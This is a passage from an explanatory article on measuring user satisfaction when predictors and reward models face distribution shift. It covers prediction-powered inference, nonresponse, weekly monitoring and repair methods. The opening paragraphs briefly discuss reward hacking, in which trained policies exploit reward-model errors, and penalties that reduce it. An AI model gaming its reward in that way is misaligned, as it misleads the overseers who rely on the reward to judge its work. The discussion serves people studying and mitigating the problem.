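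The researchers trained 80 small policies with this penalty and 80 without it, using the average of their ten reward models as the reward. Of the policies trained without the penalty, 29% ended up worse than the original policy, compared with 5% of those trained with it. Average quality did not differ significantly. The researchers measured quality with a larger reward model, so the result only shows protection against ensemble errors that the larger model can detect. The supporting theory assumes that the reward models' errors are independent and average zero, so it does not cover shared errors, which an ensemble is worst at detecting.

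*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reports up to 93.6% fewer reward hacking incidents in tests on grid worlds and simulated robots, not language models. The method explicitly assumes that an upper bound on the reward's error rises with uncertainty. This is plausible when errors come from too little data, but may not hold when the training labels measure the wrong thing.

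Meta's heart predictor, for example, could have correctly predicted, with high confidence, that a goodbye would get a heart. A penalty for uncertainty would then have done little to prevent the unwanted goodbyes.

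## Checking and correcting with fresh labels from the new context

Fresh ratings from the new context can reveal errors missed by warning signs based on the predictor and its inputs. If a company collects ratings for 200 randomly chosen new chats and compares the ratings with the predictions, it can detect concept shift, errors shared by a whole ensemble, and high-confidence mistakes.

More ratings from the old context cannot replace fresh labels from the new one. *Resolution Is Not Accessibility* (2026) gives the example of a classifier of clothing images that also has to work on images rotated by 20 degrees. Given the paper's assumed limit on the effect of rotation, labelling both original and rotated images could establish the classifier's error to the required tolerance, but no number of labels for the original images alone could do so.

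### Prediction-powered inference

The average of the 200 ratings is already a fair estimate of satisfaction, but it makes no use of the thousands of chats that nobody rated. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two. With $N$ unrated chats $\tilde x_j$, $n$ rated chats $x_i$ with ratings $s_i$, and a predictor $f$, their estimate of the average rating is

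$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde x_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(s_i - f(x_i)\big)$$

The first term is the average prediction, and the second corrects it by the predictor's average error on the rated chats. The 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{error}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{f}^2}{N}}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{error}}$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations of the errors and the predictions.

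Suppose a company wants to know what share of a new product's users are satisfied. The average prediction on 10,000 unrated chats is 0.80. On 200 rated chats, the predictions average 0.79, but only 68% of users say they are satisfied. The corrected estimate is $0.80 + (0.68 - 0.79)$, or 0.69. If the standard deviation is 0.4 for the prediction errors and 0.2 for the predictions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.63 to 0.75.

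The gap of 0.11 between predictions and ratings is also evidence that the predictor is off in the new context. Its standard error is $0.4/\sqrt{200}$, or 0.028, so the gap is almost four standard errors. A gap this large would occur by chance about once in 10,000 samples if the predictor were right on average. Smaller gaps take more ratings to detect. The company would need about 500 ratings to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.05.

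This tests only the average. In the earlier example of two products with opposite success rates for role-play and image requests, the average prediction was exactly right even though the ranking was reversed. The company should also compute the AUROC or correlation on the rated chats. A sample of 200 is easily enough to tell an AUROC of 0.25 from one of 0.75.

The method makes no assumptions about the predictor's accuracy, but the correction must use ratings that the predictor was not trained on. A predictor usually makes smaller errors on its own training data, so reusing those ratings makes the correction too small and the interval too narrow. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) call this double-dipping in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* and demonstrate it on housing prices. If the same ratings have to serve both purposes, the company can use the method from *Cross-Prediction-Powered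 Inference* (2023), which divides the ratings into several groups and predicts each group with a model trained on the others.

### How many ratings a predictor can save

In the example, the 200 ratings alone would give an interval from 0.62 to 0.74, only slightly wider than the interval that also uses the predictions. Adding the predictions narrows the interval about as much as 70 extra ratings would. More unrated chats would hardly narrow it further, because almost all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 errors.

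Poor predictions can make the confidence interval wider than the one from ratings alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this in large samples by multiplying the predictions by a weight chosen from the data. If the predictions are uninformative, the weight is close to zero and the estimate is close to the ordinary average of the ratings. With very few ratings, the weight is unreliable. Song and colleagues cite a result that, for normally distributed data, the predictor helps only if its correlation with the ratings exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, where $n$ is the number of ratings. This threshold is 0.19 for 30 ratings and 0.07 for 200.

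Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for the number of ratings that would be equally informative without a predictor:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - \rho^2(1 - n/N)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between predictions and ratings, and $N$ is the total number of chats. For 200 ratings and 10,000 chats, the formula gives these results.

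| Correlation with ratings | Equivalent number of ratings |
|---|---|
| 0.29 | 218 |
| 0.45 | 249 |
| 0.63 | 329 |
| 0.80 | 536 |

Based on simulations, Arawjo recommends a correlation of at least 0.63 and at least 30 randomly chosen human labels for each system in a comparison. A predictor with a correlation below about 0.45 is probably not worth using. Most satisfaction predictors tested on users' own ratings fall below that level, so fresh ratings help mainly to find and correct their errors rather than to reduce the number of labels needed.

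The correction is still needed when the correlation is high. In Arawjo's simulations of rating scales, uncorrected LLM judges were most likely to produce false differences between systems when their agreement with people was around 0.8 to 0.9, a level often called "almost perfect". This is probably because a judge with little random error makes even a small, consistent bias towards one system look statistically significant. Prediction-powered inference kept the rate of false findings near the intended 5%.

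### Combining ratings and predictions for a coding agent

Chen and colleagues used this approach to compare versions of OpenHands. Their predictions came from a random forest trained on the 1,747 rated sessions, the best of the trained models mentioned earlier, with a correlation of 0.29 with users' ratings. The table shows the estimated change in satisfaction for four changes to the agent, with 95% intervals.

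| Change | Ratings only | Ratings and predictions | Interval narrower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 | +3.9% (−4.0 to +11.8) | +5.0% (+2.0 to +8.1) | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 | −7.5% (−13.6 to −1.3) | −6.9% (−11.6 to −2.1) | 23% |
| Showing users the agent's plan | +5.3% (−0.3 to +10.9) | +3.1% (+1.4 to +4.9) | 69% |
| Changing when the agent summarises its memory | +3.2% (−4.7 to +11.0) | +5.8% (−1.6 to +13.2) | 6% |

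The intervals were 39.5% narrower on average, and two results that had been inconclusive became statistically significant. Narrowing an interval that much with ratings alone would take nearly three times as many of them.

But the gain is much larger than the predictor's accuracy would suggest. By Arawjo's formula, a correlation of 0.29 should narrow the intervals by only about 4%. Narrowing them by 61% or 69% would take a correlation above 0.9. Chen and colleagues attribute the variation between comparisons to how well the predictor explains each sample, but a difference this large is hard to believe. Training the random forest on the same ratings later used to correct it would produce intervals like these, though other differences between the two analyses could also be responsible. Until someone repeats the comparison with predictions for held-out sessions, the ratings-only intervals are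 safer to rely on.

The study also illustrates why a company needs ratings from its own users. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven coding benchmarks, yet users gave the version with GPT-5 lower ratings.

### When only some users answer

Prediction-powered inference assumes that the rated chats are a random sample. Choosing chats at random is easy, but users can decline to answer.

If the chance that a user gives a rating depends only on things the company can observe, weighting the ratings can correct the estimate. Suppose half of all sessions are long, and the predictor is 0.20 too high on long sessions and 0.02 too high on short ones. Its true average error is 0.11. If users of long sessions give ratings three times as often, they supply 75% of the ratings, and the measured error is 0.155. With an average prediction of 0.80, the company would then estimate satisfaction at 0.645 instead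 of 0.69. Giving each rating from a short session three times as much weight removes the bias.

The company has to estimate these response rates and may get them wrong. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) combines weighting with a model of the outcome. Such estimates are "doubly robust", meaning they are right in large samples if either the weights or the outcome model is right. The weights and the outcome model both still depend on the assumption that observed features explain who answers.

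Weighting cannot fix the estimate if users' satisfaction affects whether they answer, as in the earlier example of voluntary ratings. If dissatisfied users answer twice as often and the predictor gives every chat the same score, the "corrected" estimate will be 0.53 instead of the true 0.69. Song and colleagues found that every method they tested was biased in this situation, including the ordinary average of the labels.

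A high response rate limits the error that nonresponse can cause. If 60% of the users in a random sample answer and 70% of them are satisfied, the share for the whole sample could be from 42% to 82%. If 90% answer, the range is 63% to 73%. A company may therefore learn more by following up persistently with 200 randomly chosen users than by collecting thousands of voluntary ratings.

Comparing two versions of a product is safer because the bias may be similar for both and cancel out, but it won't cancel if one version changes which users leave ratings. In the OpenHands study, rated sessions averaged 19.2 user messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and 13.5 with GPT-5. The researchers suggest that GPT-5 users often gave up earlier, and people who give up may also be less likely to leave a rating.

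### Checking every week

Repeated checks produce false alarms. If a company tests a perfectly good predictor every week at the usual 5% level, with new ratings each time, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year ($1 - 0.95^{52}$).

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% among the 52 checks, which raises the threshold from about two standard errors to 3.3. The gap of 0.11 in the example would still trigger an alarm. But this method treats each week separately, so it can miss a small decline that lasts for months.

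Sequential tests combine the evidence from all weeks and remain valid however often the company looks. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) presents tests that ignore harmless changes and raise an alarm only if performance gets substantially worse. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, add prediction-powered inference to this approach:

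1. Before launch, the company uses labelled source data to calculate an upper limit on the model's normal error rate.
2. After launch, it labels a few cases at each step and uses an auxiliary model to estimate the labels of the rest. Together these give an estimate of the average error since launch.
3. It calculates a lower limit on the true average. With high probability, this limit is correct at every step, not just at one chosen in advance.
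4. It raises an alarm when the lower limit after launch exceeds the upper limit from before launch by more than a set tolerance.

To test this, the researchers monitored a small language model that answered questions, using one labelled and 15 unlabelled answers per step. They made the questions harder from step 200 onwards, and the average error passed the permitted level at step 280. The alarm came at around step 500, compared with step 530 for a test that used only labels. Better auxiliary models gave earlier alarms, at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 and step 509 with a small Qwen model.

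The method therefore still needed more than 200 labels after the error became too high. It also allowed a false alarm in up to 25% of runs, and a stricter limit would delay the alarm further. These questions had correct answers, so the auxiliary model was probably more useful than it would be for satisfaction.

Because the test uses the average error since launch, a long good record can hide a recent problem. Suppose the error rises by 0.20 after 100 good weeks, and the tolerance is 0.05. The average would take another 34 weeks to exceed the tolerance, even with perfect measurement. Restarting the average with each new release would help.

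### Which labels to collect

The best labels for a check depend on its purpose. In the experiment mentioned earlier, where three annotators judged the same pairs of chatbot responses, Nie and colleagues also trained reward models on choices that were not unanimous. The table shows the accuracy of the models that score one response at a time.

| Training labels | Tested on unanimous labels | Tested on one random annotator's labels |
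|---|---|---|
| None of these choices | 66.8% | 59.0% |
| Unanimous choices only | 70.9% | 59.0% |
| All three annotators' choices | 70.6% | 58.9% |
| One random annotator's choice per pair | 71.0% | 60.2% |

Training improved accuracy by about four points on unanimous labels but barely changed it on single labels. A company that tested only on single labels might have concluded that training was useless. Single labels were still good enough for training, presumably because the annotators' individual errors averaged out over many pairs, so it makes sense to pay for several labels per item on a small test set and use single labels for training.

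Unanimous labels are unsuitable for estimating average satisfaction. Dropping the cases on which people disagree leaves a sample that no longer represents the product, and some of that disagreement may reflect real differences in taste. For an average, a fixed budget of $B$ annotations goes furthest when each annotator rates a different chat. With $k$ annotations per chat, the variance of the average is

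$$\frac{k\,V_{\text{chats}} + V_{\text{annotators}}}{B}$$

where $V_{\text{chats}}$ is the variation between chats and $V_{\text{annotators}}$ is the variation between annotators on the same chat. The variance is lowest when $k = 1$.

Some chats can have a higher chance of selection than others. A company worried about its Hindi-speaking users could sample their chats ten times as often, as long as it records the selection probabilities and weights the ratings accordingly. This gives a more precise estimate for that group without biasing the overall average.

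The choice of question matters at least as much, because fresh labels can correct predictions only of the quantity they measure. To find out whether people come to regret advice they liked at the time, a company would have to ask some of them again a few weeks later.

### Matching the repair to the shift

Once a check finds a problem, the company can use the corrected average straight away, but the predictor's scores for individual chats are still wrong. The table lists four repairs, starting with those that need the fewest ratings from the new context.

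| Repair | New ratings needed for the repair | Shifts it can fix | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-invariant training | None | Covariate shift | Assumes shared preferences |
| Borrowing from emotion-labelled chat | None | Covariate shift | Emotion is not the same as satisfaction |
| Recalibration | None in special cases, otherwise dozens to hundreds | Changes in the base rate or rating scale | Usually leaves the ranking unchanged |
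| Retraining | Hundreds to thousands | All four kinds | Needs enough representative ratings |

Even the repairs that need no new ratings need some afterwards to test whether they worked.

Wu and Choudhury's domain-invariant method, DIAL, uses preferences from the source context and unlabelled text from both contexts. Two small components take the language model's internal representation of each prompt and response as input. One, the critic, learns to give different scores to source and target text, and the other learns to predict the source preferences. Training then adjusts the language model to make the critic's task harder while keeping the preference predictions accurate. If this succeeds, the representation keeps the information relevant to preferences without the differences between the two contexts.

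The researchers trained reward models on English preferences between Reddit answers and tested them on translations. On science questions, DIAL raised accuracy from 0.57 to 0.63 in Korean, from 0.62 to 0.68 in Thai and from 0.59 to 0.62 in Chinese. These scores were as good as those from training on preferences in the target language. DIAL had no room to improve accuracy on a set of simple explanations in Chinese, because the English-trained model already matched one trained on Chinese. It scored 0.67 there, compared with 0.68 without DIAL.

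These results concern covariate shift only, because the target texts were machine translations with the original preference labels.

Domain-invariant training can do harm when people in the two contexts want different things. If beginners like long explanations and professionals don't, a predictor needs information about which group the user belongs to. If training removes that information, the predictor has to give a long explanation the same score for both groups. The method can also fail when preferences are the same but the base rate of satisfaction differs. Suppose users are satisfied with 80% of source chats and 50% of target chats. If the representations have exactly the same distribution in both contexts, the predictor will label the same share of chats satisfying in each. A predictor that is always right in the source will therefore label 80% of target chats satisfying, which makes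 it wrong about at least 30% of all target chats.

Satisfaction ratings for task-oriented conversations are scarce, so *User Satisfaction Modeling with Domain Adaptation in Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Pan, Ma and colleagues, 2022) instead uses large public collections of casual conversation labelled with emotions. Its model learns signs of satisfaction from the casual conversations while reducing the differences between its representations of the two kinds of dialogue. It also learns to recognise what users are doing in the task-oriented conversations. On two benchmarks, it outperformed existing adaptation methods that use no ratings from the task-oriented conversations.

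Emotion labels from the new context can help a predictor recognise frustration or gratitude there, but emotions often have causes unrelated to the system. Someone arranging a funeral may be sad and still satisfied with the assistant. Users may also abandon a failed booking without expressing any emotion.

Recalibration changes the predictor's scores without retraining it. In the example with 200 ratings, the company could subtract 0.11 from every prediction. This would correct the average but leave the ranking of chats unchanged, so it would not help the product choose between two responses. If the errors differ between groups, such as English and Hindi chats, each group needs its own correction. The adjustment to each user's past ratings described earlier makes a separate correction for each user.

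A change in the base rate can sometimes be corrected without new ratings. In the warehouse example, 10% of satisfied customers and 20% of dissatisfied ones ended their chats with "ok". After the failure, 15% of all chats ended that way. If $p$ is the new share of satisfied customers, then

$$0.10p + 0.20(1-p) = 0.15$$

which gives $p = 0.5$. Angelopoulos and colleagues used the same principle to count plankton in images from 2014 with labels from 2013, after plankton had become more or less common relative to other matter. Their interval contained the true count, while the uncorrected one did not. The calculation is valid only if satisfied and dissatisfied customers still write as they did before. A small sample of new ratings can test this, since half of the customers should be satisfied overall, but only a third of those who write "ok".

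Retraining on ratings from the new context can fix all four kinds of shift, because the predictor can learn what the new conversations look like and how people rate them. It takes more data than recalibration, and small amounts can have mixed effects. For example, adding 30 calls to the bus estimator's training data improved its ranking of device-support calls but made it miss more failures. Pooling old and new data worked well for Meta's reward models, probably because annotators' standards had stayed much the same. If standards have changed, training on the old ratings makes the predictor less accurate in the new context. The company can then give the old ratings less weight, or include the context of each rating as an input to the predictor.
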